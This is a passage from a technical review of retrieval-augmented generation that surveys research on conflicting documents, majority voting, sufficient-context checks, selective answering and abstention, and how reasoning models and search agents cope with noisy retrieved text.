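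The classification step can be cheap. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options without generating text. The models were 50.0% to 67.0% accurate and cost at most $0.41 per thousand questions, against $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Gemini handled only the quarter of questions on which the decision model was least certain, eight of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost. However, with about 400 questions, the comparison could miss a loss of several points.

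Removing the publication dates made no significant difference to any of these classifiers. Khatri and colleagues infer that the models recognise outdated pages from wording such as "former" or "as of". The ferry guide has no such wording, so only its date shows that it is old. A system should therefore give the generator the dates and tell it to use them.

### Reading each document separately

When a model reads all of the documents in one prompt, a minority answer can go unnoticed. The alternative is to give each document to the model in a separate call and combine the results. For the ferry question, the readers should return more than a number:

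| Document | Time | Port | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 minutes | Port Hale | From March 2025 |
| 2 | 50 minutes | Port Hale | 2019 |
| 3 | 80 minutes | Cray Bay | 2025 |

A final call, or ordinary code, can then group the rows by port and choose the latest date in each group. If the readers return only "35", "50" and "80", the final step lacks the ports and dates it needs to reconcile the documents.

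Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, add a debate to this procedure. In their system, MADAM-RAG, each copy of the same language model receives one document and generates an answer with reasons. Another call to that model, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a summary. The copies receive the summary in the next round and may revise their answers. The debate stops when no answer changes, or after three rounds.

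The researchers also built a benchmark, RAMDocs, that mixes ambiguity, false information and irrelevant text. It has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. One asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. The researchers added up to two documents with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, such as 1998, and up to two irrelevant documents. Each question comes with 5.53 documents on average. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

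The table compares a single prompt containing all the documents (first figure) with MADAM-RAG (second figure). AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions and no false documents. The part of FaithEval used here has false documents, but each question has only one right answer.

| Model | RAMDocs | AmbigDocs | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 → 34.4 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 27.3 → 43.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 20.6 → 26.4 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 38.5 → 57.7 |
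| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 → 28.0 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 21.0 → 38.5 |

The gains are large when there is one kind of problem and small when there are several. Llama's gain on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500, which could be chance. No model answered more than about a third of the RAMDocs questions correctly, though the scoring is strict and gives no credit for an answer with two of three valid years.

RAMDocs also doesn't specify how a model should recognise a false document. If one page gives the basketball player's birth year as 1963 and an otherwise identical page gives 1998, the texts alone don't show which is right. The model has to use its memory or count documents, and counting usually works here because an average set has 3.84 documents with a valid answer and only 0.61 with a false one. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a system can find the correct answer when most of the documents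 are wrong.

Most of MADAM-RAG's benefit seems to come from the aggregator. With Llama on FaithEval, Wang and colleagues attribute 19 points to the aggregator and 5.3 to the extra rounds. On RAMDocs, the share of MADAM-RAG's answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% after one round to 68.6% after three.

For n documents and t rounds, the debate takes about t(n + 1) calls. The methods in the first three rows of this table put all the documents in each prompt.

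| Procedure | Calls with 10 documents |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 |
| Name the type and answer together | 1 |
| Name the type, then answer | 2 |
| Separate reading and one aggregation | 11 |
| Debate, two to three rounds | 22 to 33 |

The readers in a round can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the total computation. Further rounds bring only a small gain, so a builder should try one round of reading and aggregation before adding a debate.

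Reading documents separately works only if the model extracts each document's answer accurately. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) applied a similar method to Chinese and English documents with Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 96.7% when the documents followed fixed templates but fell to 30.0%, below the single-call baselines, when the same facts appeared in more natural wording. With perfect extraction, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the errors came from extraction rather than grouping. A stronger model would probably lose less accuracy, but the result shows that tests on templated text can greatly overstate how well a method works.

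### Why counting documents fails

Choosing the answer that most documents support works only under certain conditions. If n documents each give one of two answers, and each is independently right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) applies Condorcet's jury theorem to votes among language models. The theorem can also be applied to retrieved documents. If five documents each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of documents grows.

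The theorem fails when the documents are not independent. If four of the five copy the same source, the majority is right only when that source is right, which is 70% of the time, because the copies add no evidence. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof that voting among language models can systematically settle on wrong answers when the models' errors are highly correlated, and copied documents are an extreme case of such correlation. For example, if two blogs repeat the 50 minutes in the old ferry guide, the vote becomes three to one for the wrong time.

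Majority voting is unreliable even with independent documents if most of them are wrong. If each document is right with probability p = 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding more documents lowers that figure. Having mostly wrong documents is likely after a fact changes, since many old pages stay online. When a question is ambiguous, a vote also discards every valid answer except the most common one.

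The number of documents supporting an answer affects whether a language model includes it. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that each had two valid answers, using no false or irrelevant documents. They kept one document for the first answer and increased the number for the second from one to three. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, because it more often left out the answer with less support. The loss was smaller with MADAM-RAG.

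False documents hurt accuracy far more. When each of the two valid answers had one supporting document, adding as many as three documents that supported the same false answer lowered accuracy with a single prompt by 46%. MADAM-RAG did better than the other methods but also lost accuracy. Reading documents separately prevents one from making the model overlook another, but four copies of a document still give the aggregator four matching reports. A system should therefore try to group documents that share a source or much of their wording and count each group once.

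Models can still follow the majority of documents even when contradictions are pointed out to them. Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims the documents disputed and let them answer again. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose by 1 to 4 points. But when asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model dropped the correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal, because four documents said that chewing it was illegal.

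A single false document can instead go unnoticed. Khatri and colleagues took 96 sets of documents that agreed and changed one document in each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 28% of the altered sets as free of contradiction. This error is harmless if the generator follows the majority, but the model would be just as likely to miss a single correct document among false ones.

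There is less evidence on the effect of document order. Hou and colleagues swapped their two passages, got similar scores, and concluded that the models had no position bias. But their scoring could not have detected one, because an answer that gives only one side gets the same mark whichever side it gives, so a model that always repeated the first passage would score the same in both orders. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the documents, Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned a different type to 9.4% of questions, compared with 3.4% when they repeated the same prompt. Among the decision models, shuffling changed the type for 5.4% to 42.1% of questions, though overall accuracy rarely changed.

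None of these results shows how often a document's position decides which of two contradictory answers a model gives. A builder can measure this by running a sample of sets of contradictory documents in both orders and recording the model's answers. If the model gives the answer from the same position in both orders, its choice depends on position rather than evidence.

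## Deciding whether the context is enough to answer

A semantic search returns its top k passages even when nothing in the index answers the question, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. Unlike a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page, a retriever doesn't signal that the evidence is missing. The prompt is then filled with passages that are related to the question but don't answer it, and it looks much like one from a successful search.

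*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means and what usually causes it is highly relevant but does not name the laboratory. If the model treats the passage as support, it has to supply the name itself.

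Models also decline less often when they have documents. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Most of that drop was appropriate, since 77.4% of the questions came with enough evidence. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. The questions with insufficient documents may be harder, but that can't explain the whole increase. They make up at least 22.6% of each dataset in the study, so even if all of Gemma's errors without documents fell on them, its error rate there would have been at most about 45%.

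### What counts as sufficient context

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born.

Sufficiency is stricter than relevance, as the 404 passage shows. It also differs from entailment, which tests whether the context supports a known answer. A context that entails the reference answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer. A working system has no reference answer, so it can check sufficiency but not entailment of the correct answer.

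When a question depends on several facts, the context is sufficient only if it states all of them, because the model may combine stated facts but may not assume missing ones. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Names shared by several people or places need similar care. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, because it separates the two people and answers the question for each. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient if the question asks for the country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the context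 sufficient, because it points to the Paris in France.

A sufficiency check protects against missing evidence but not false evidence, because a context can be sufficient and still be wrong. If the only passage on "On the Road Again" stated without a disclaimer that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, it would support a plausible answer and so pass the test. Joren and colleagues accept this because a system can't know the true answer when the user asks, and because reference answers contain mistakes too. Documents that contradict each other are usually insufficient, unless they explain the difference.

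A yes-or-no label also doesn't record partial evidence. *CLADE* (2026) studies passages that are true but too general, which narrow down the answer without settling it, and reports that they are enough to make models answer when they should abstain. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) considers questions with several parts, only some of which the documents cover. The right response is to answer the covered parts and abstain on the rest, but a single label doesn't show which parts are covered.

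### Labelling contexts automatically

Joren and colleagues labelled contexts in bulk by prompting a language model to break each question into steps, check each step against the documents, and then decide whether the context was enough to answer the question. They tested this and other methods on 115 cases that people had labelled.

| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
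| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a 24B grading model | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with no example | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an 11B entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% |

With 115 cases, the 93% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Chen and colleagues found lower accuracy on harder cases, in which they paired a sufficient set of passages with an insufficient one that was hard to tell apart from it. The question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", for example, needs a passage that names Bong Joon-ho and another that gives his year of birth. Replacing the second with a passage on the film's 2019 award makes the set insufficient, though it is still on topic and contains a year. The score is the share of pairs in which a method rates the sufficient set higher, with ties counting as half. If the method gives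 only yes-or-no labels, the score equals the average of its accuracy on sufficient sets and its accuracy on insufficient sets.

The prompt of Joren and colleagues scored 0.784 with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from 2026, meaning that about 78% of its labels were right. The same prompt scored 0.540 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score 0.5. A builder should therefore not assume 93% accuracy on near misses from a real retriever.

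The labels suggest that many benchmark questions come without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues found insufficient context for 55.4% of MuSiQue questions, which is surprising because they used only answerable questions, each with its own supporting text. The hand-labelled cases came from other question sets, so nobody checked the labelling model on MuSiQue, and it may have been too strict about chains of facts. GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions labelled as having insufficient context, although models in the study by Levy and colleagues could answer hardly any such questions from memory.

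### What models do with too little evidence

Of the hand-labelled cases, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. These cases show the models' behaviour most clearly, though a single case changes a group's result by about 2 percentage points.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Right, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |
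| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 19.2 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 9.6 |

Claude gave wrong answers to only 3.2% of questions when the documents contained enough evidence but to more than a third when they didn't, so its skill at reading documents did not carry over to noticing when evidence was missing.

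On the three larger question sets, the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, far more often than in the table. Labelling errors probably account for some of the difference. Joren and colleagues also describe cases in which a model can answer correctly without sufficient context. A guess at a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and guessing which of two bands has more members isn't much harder. Sometimes the documents supply most of the facts in a chain of reasoning, and the model fills in the rest from its training. Abstaining whenever the label is "insufficient" would lose these correct answers, but an operator who promises that the documents support every answer should do so anyway.

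Telling a model to abstain when the context is insufficient doesn't reliably work. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions with insufficient evidence, and refused to answer up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. For Qwen3-32B, these rates were 48.7% and 11.7%, respectively.

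Setiawan (2026) seems to find the opposite in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, told to abstain if the context was insufficient, answered at most 1% of questions when all five passages were highly ranked but lacked the answer. The difference may come from the output format, which forced each model to choose explicitly between "answer" and "abstain", and from how close the passages came to answering the question. Chen and colleagues built many of their cases by removing one link from otherwise good evidence, or by writing an unanswerable question about the passage itself.

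In another condition, Setiawan replaced the answer in a gold passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as one singer's name with another's, so that one passage supported a false answer. With the same instruction to abstain, the models now answered 41.6% of questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about sufficiency lowered the share of questions answered only to 37.8%. This follows from the definition of sufficiency, since the altered passage does contain a plausible answer.

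Abstaining when the answer disagreed with the model's closed-book answer cut the rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the answers that the model had got right from good passages. Setiawan presents this check as a diagnostic rather than a remedy.

### Whether reasoning models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason at length before answering often detect missing information but answer anyway. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and others come with a text that omits a necessary detail. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

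To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

- DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B;
- s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B.

The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average when abstaining was the right response. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training had raised accuracy on answerable questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning text often expressed doubt or invented the missing detail before the model gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to decline them.

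Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training reward is the cause, because it favours definite answers that a program can check. In a separate series of models with published intermediate versions, abstention also fell after the training stage that used such rewards. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

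These results should be applied to retrieval with some caution. Many of the questions come with no documents, and the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed across levels of reasoning effort. The reasoning models are also old, and developers may have trained newer ones to abstain. Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna only to judge contexts, so their study does not show how often a leading 2026 model answers without enough evidence.

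### Selective generation

If the generator can't be trusted to abstain, a separate component can decide which of its answers to release. Joren and colleagues call this selective generation. It combines the model's confidence with the sufficiency label, in these steps:

1. The generator answers the question and estimates the probability that it is right. For commercial models, one prompt asks for the two likeliest answers with their probabilities. For open models, the system samples 20 answers and repeatedly asks the model whether they are correct.
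2. FLAMe, which is cheaper than Gemini, labels the context sufficient or insufficient. It reads 1,600 tokens at a time and accepts the whole context if any one chunk is sufficient, so it may miss evidence spread over several chunks.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the two signals: P(wrong) = σ(w₀ + w₁ · confidence + w₂ · label), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and the label is 1 or 0.
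4. The system releases the answer if the predicted risk is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Moving the threshold trades coverage (the share of questions answered) against selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). Suppose a system that answers all 100 questions gets 60 right. This invented table starts with the safest group of questions and adds the other groups one at a time.

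| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context, high confidence | 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Adding sufficient context, low confidence | 60% | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Adding insufficient context, high confidence | 80% | 57 | 23 | 71% |
| Adding insufficient context, low confidence | 100% | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Using confidence alone, the system would answer the two high-confidence groups. That is also 60 questions, but only 45 answers would be right, or 75% instead of 80%. Using the sufficiency label alone would match the 80%, but the system couldn't be adjusted to answer more or fewer questions.

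The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, then answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, the system should answer any group with accuracy above 50%, so it should stop at 60% coverage. With c = 3, the cutoff is 75% and only the first group qualifies.

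Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 points where it helped. On HotpotQA, Gemma gained more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 at about 70% coverage. Gemma did not gain on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly and the regression gave the label a weight of zero.

The method works with any generator because it leaves the generator unchanged. Its main drawbacks are that it requires extra calls to a second model and a sample of questions with known answers. A builder should refit the regression after changing the generator or the corpus, since either change can alter how often answers with a given confidence are correct.

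### Fine-tuning on the labels

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral-7B to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions and, in two of three versions, replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". The table shows the results on MuSiQue.

| Version | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| Original answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 |
| "I don't know" for random questions | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 |
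| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 |

Every fine-tuned version abstained less and made more errors than the original model, and the same happened on HotpotQA. The "I don't know" examples increased abstention only compared with fine-tuning on the original answers.

This is weak evidence against such training in general. The researchers describe the training as unstable, and they selected the saved version with the most correct answers, which favours models that rarely abstain.

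### Searching again and critiquing passages

Abstaining is the right response if the evidence doesn't exist, but sometimes the retriever has merely failed to find it. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed checking the retrieved documents and searching the web if they look poor. Their evaluator, a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters, gives each document a relevance score between −1 and 1. The scores lead to one of three actions:

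- **Correct**: at least one document scores above an upper threshold. The system splits the documents into short strips and keeps the relevant ones.
- **Incorrect**: every document scores below a lower threshold. The system discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous**: anything in between. The system uses both the retained strips and the web results.

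The third action makes the system less dependent on the evaluator. Yan and colleagues found that with only the first two actions, the evaluator's mistakes affected results too easily.

Yalavarthi (2026) retested the method with a newer generator in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. On 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the method scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for ordinary RAG. However, the ordinary system received only the top-ranked document, so part of the 3-point gain may come from having more text to choose from. Yalavarthi also ran the test only once.

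In this reproduction, adding a web-search step that used Wikipedia raised accuracy on the "ambiguous" questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. Accuracy on the other questions must therefore have fallen, and Yalavarthi doesn't explain why. A commercial search engine might do better.

The evaluator seems to rely mainly on matching names. In nine examples that Yalavarthi analysed, a person's name appearing in both the question and the document raised the score, while a correct document for "Who directed *Titanic*?" got a low score. On questions about people's religion, the evaluator most often chose "correct", but the system answered only 5.0% of them correctly. The documents were probably about the right person but omitted their religion. The method was supposed to catch such near misses, but a relevance score does not detect them.

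In *Self-RAG*, first posted in 2023, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected to systems that fetch a fixed number of passages whether or not the question needs them. They trained a model to write reflection tokens along with its answer. These tokens indicate whether to retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the output is supported and complete. The generator needs special training, so an operator can't add the method to a closed commercial model.

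Chen and colleagues later tested both systems' judgments on their pairs of sufficient and insufficient passages. Corrective RAG's evaluator scored 0.632 and Self-RAG's scored 0.746, the highest among the earlier methods that run locally. On pairs of real search results, Self-RAG's score fell to 0.674. Both systems use their judgments to choose the next step, although neither was designed to judge sufficiency.

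### A cheap check before generation

Chen and colleagues' own method, RINSE, adds up three signals, each aimed at a different kind of gap. The first checks whether each part of the question has a matching passage. The second uses a small reading model to look for a span of text that could be an answer. The third comes from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the top five passages together, which helps when the evidence is spread over several of them.

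RINSE scored 0.837 on the constructed pairs and 0.813 on real search results, compared with 0.784 and 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna. The comparison somewhat favours RINSE, because it outputs a graded score while GPT-6 Luna could only answer yes or no. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, less time than any of the 12 generators needed for a short answer.

A good ranking score does not guarantee good decisions about when to answer. When RINSE was used as a gate to decide whether to call the generators, the share of cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the context was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. The test had equal numbers of each, but a working retriever may find enough evidence most of the time. If 80% of contexts are sufficient, the gate blocks about 6.2 answers with enough evidence per 100 questions and 2.5 without it.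 These numbers are equal when about 62% of contexts are sufficient. Above that share, the gate makes sense only if an unsupported answer is considerably worse than a needless refusal, or if a blocked question leads to another search instead of a refusal.

As in noise tests, randomly mismatching questions and passages makes the task too easy. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about single passages, counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself, word counting succeeded 57.3% of the time.

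### Checks in deployed systems

Rashtchian and Juan recommend adding a sufficiency check before generation, retrieving more context or reranking when the check fails, and tuning an abstention threshold. Google used ideas from the research in a reranker for its Vertex AI RAG Engine. But the reranker orders passages by relevance, so users who want a sufficiency check still have to build one.

LlamaIndex's *Corrective RAG Workflow*, a template for developers, uses GPT-4 to judge relevance and a commercial service to search the web. A prompted GPT-4 thus replaces the trained evaluator, which worked better than prompted ChatGPT when Yan and colleagues compared the two. GPT-4 is a stronger model than ChatGPT, but it still judges whether documents are relevant, not whether they contain enough to answer the question.

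Some checks use only the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model whether a question is unanswerable, ambiguous or based on a false premise. The 404 question would pass, since it is clear and has an answer. Only a check that also uses the retrieved passages can detect that the laboratory's name is missing from them.

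## Prompts, longer reasoning and search agents under noise

Rerankers, pruners and sufficiency checks all add a component around the generator. It would be simpler to leave the noise in the prompt and get the generator to ignore it, either through an instruction or through longer reasoning before it answers.

### Early attempts with instructions and notes

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems, such as a sentence about a third person's height in a problem about two people's ages. Accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information recovered part of the loss, as did sampling several answers and taking the most common one. But a retrieved passage about the right subject and the wrong year is harder to recognise as irrelevant than these added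 sentences.

*Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a short note on each passage, stating whether it helps with the question, before answering. The method helped most when every passage was irrelevant. The model was Llama-2-7B trained on notes written by ChatGPT, so the results don't show how much writing notes would help a model without that training.

### Retrieval questions in NoisyBench

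*Lost in the Noise* tests seven models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, three of which involve retrieval. Each question appears in four conditions: no distractor, random documents, unrelated chat conversations, and hard negatives. The distractors come before the question, and most are longer than 12,000 tokens.

The table gives scores on the retrieval sets with no distractor, then with random documents, then with hard negatives.

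| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 → 65.1 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 81.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 85.0 → 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 → 57.2 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 74.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 73.7 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 51.2 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 41.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 69.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 53.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 74.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 74.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 → 50.2 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 60.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 64.0 → 22.2 |
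| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 41.2 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 66.0 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 68.0 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 32.3 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 71.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 45.0 → 8.1 |

These scores are more lenient than ordinary accuracy because they use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. k is 8 for benchmarks that don't specify it, which presumably include MultihopRAG and MuSiQue. A model that is right on 20% of its attempts would then score 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Even so, with hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro apparently failed all eight attempts on about two-thirds of the MultihopRAG questions.

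A drop that large could mean that the hard negatives had replaced the gold passages, and the paper doesn't state whether those passages stayed in the prompt. Levy and colleagues found that models could answer almost no MuSiQue questions from memory, so the high scores without distractors show that those prompts contained the evidence. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b still scored above 60 on MuSiQue with hard negatives, so their prompts must usually have contained it too. The scores of the other five models don't show whether the gold passages stayed in their prompts.

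The paper first reports that Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG and 22.2 on MuSiQue with hard negatives, but a later table gives its baseline scores under the same condition as 61.0 and 46.5. The two models with the smallest losses on these sets were also the only two run through Together AI, an outside hosting service, so a difference in how the researchers built the prompts could explain part of Gemini's drop. All seven models did worse with hard negatives on all three sets, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

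Random documents usually did less harm, and some of that harm may have come from the added length. To separate the effects of length and content, the researchers mixed different types of distractor while keeping their total length constant. The mixtures lowered scores more than any single type did, so content matters as well as length. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, robustness improved with size, but the 14B and 32B models were nearly equally robust.

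### Why the 80% drop is hard to interpret

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, comes from the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This model had the lowest starting average, and fell from 32.4 to 6.3 over the 11 datasets with hard negatives. The other six models lost between 30% and 44%.

The average is a harmonic mean, n / Σ(1/xᵢ), which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The distilled model's score on a retail customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that score accounts for 72% of the sum in the denominator (1.25 of 1.74). Without this task, the model's harmonic mean would fall by 51%, from 41.5 to 20.3. The ordinary mean of all 11 scores falls by 45%.

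The datasets also measure very different things, including mathematics, social bias and whether a model expresses a wish to survive. The customer-service tasks are scored with pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, while the other tasks require only one success.

The hard negatives also come from different sources. The retrieval sets use passages supplied with the original benchmarks, but Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the distractors for the other eight sets and checked whether they changed or revealed the correct answer. The researchers removed 2.7% of the data after these checks.

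Some of the generated text may still have made a wrong answer reasonable. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is that there is not enough information, such as which of two parents strictly obeys their husband. In a published failure on this question, the model's reasoning cites a document in which one parent, Noor, accepts her husband's view, and the model chooses Noor. If the document did include this, it gave some evidence for the answer marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528's fall on BBQ from 93.0 to 33.7 is therefore not clearly a failure to ignore irrelevant text.

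### What a better prompt recovers

The table shows three open models' scores with hard negatives, before and after the prompt was changed to a format designed to help models find and use evidence in a large set of documents.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 → 30.0 | 29.0 → 31.0 | 17.5 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.1 → 13.2 | 26.0 → 25.0 | 8.1 → 13.1 |
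| Qwen3-30B | 37.5 → 41.8 | 61.0 → 64.0 | 46.5 → 52.5 |

*Lost in the Noise* concludes that prompting rarely improves robustness. The retrieval results are slightly better than this suggests, since all three models gained 4.5 to 6 points on MuSiQue with the new prompt, but these gains are small compared with the losses. Qwen3-4B scored 70.0 on MuSiQue without distractors, and the new prompt recovered less than a tenth of the points the model lost with them.

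The harmonic mean distorts this comparison too. Across all 11 datasets, the new prompt appears to raise the distilled model's score by 128%, from 6.3 to 14.4. Much of that rise comes from the retail task, where the score went from 0.8 to 3.5. The model did worse on two of the three retrieval sets with the new prompt.

The researchers also tested three methods in which another model, Gemini 3, repeatedly revises the prompt or builds up notes to include in it. These methods brought little improvement and sometimes discarded information that the task required. Only retraining with reinforcement learning brought larger gains, mainly for the two smaller models.

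When unrelated chat conversations came after the question, the models tended to answer the last message in the conversation instead, which is another reason to put the question last.

### Whether longer reasoning causes errors

When the prompt contained distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The distractors most similar to the question led to longer reasoning and more mistakes. This alone doesn't show that the longer reasoning caused the mistakes, because a confusing distractor could cause both.

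Another test gives stronger evidence because it controls for question difficulty. The researchers generated five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks, so every rank covered the same questions. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail task but less accurate on BBQ and a set of logic problems. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark tested.

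Errors could still be causing the longer reasoning. An attempt that goes wrong early may run longer because the model keeps finding inconsistencies. Testing whether length causes errors would require setting the amount of reasoning on identical prompts, rather than letting it vary between attempts.

One published failure shows how extra reasoning could do harm. The question asks for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue, and the correct answer is Fort Davis. The model correctly identifies the state as Texas, goes through passages about Lake Superior and a mountain in Nevada, and then notes that the documents mention Fort Davis's elevation. It proposes Fort Davis, rejects it because it is a town, and finally answers Austin, where it says Dell had its headquarters. Stopping earlier would have produced the right answer, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

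### Search agents on a fixed corpus

A search agent can respond to poor results by searching again, which a model given a fixed prompt can't do, but each search can also add noise. In NoisyBench, models with tools such as a retriever and a calculator scored higher than the same models without tools when there were no distractors, but lower with any kind of distractor. The paper suggests that agents rely too heavily on what their tools return, and that early mistakes carry into later steps. However, the distractors were in the original prompt, before the agent had searched for anything.

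Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* to study noise that comes from the search itself. Its corpus stays fixed while researchers change the agent or the retriever. Each of its 830 questions, which Sharifymoghaddam and Lin also used to test rerankers, combines several clues and has a short answer that is easy to check.

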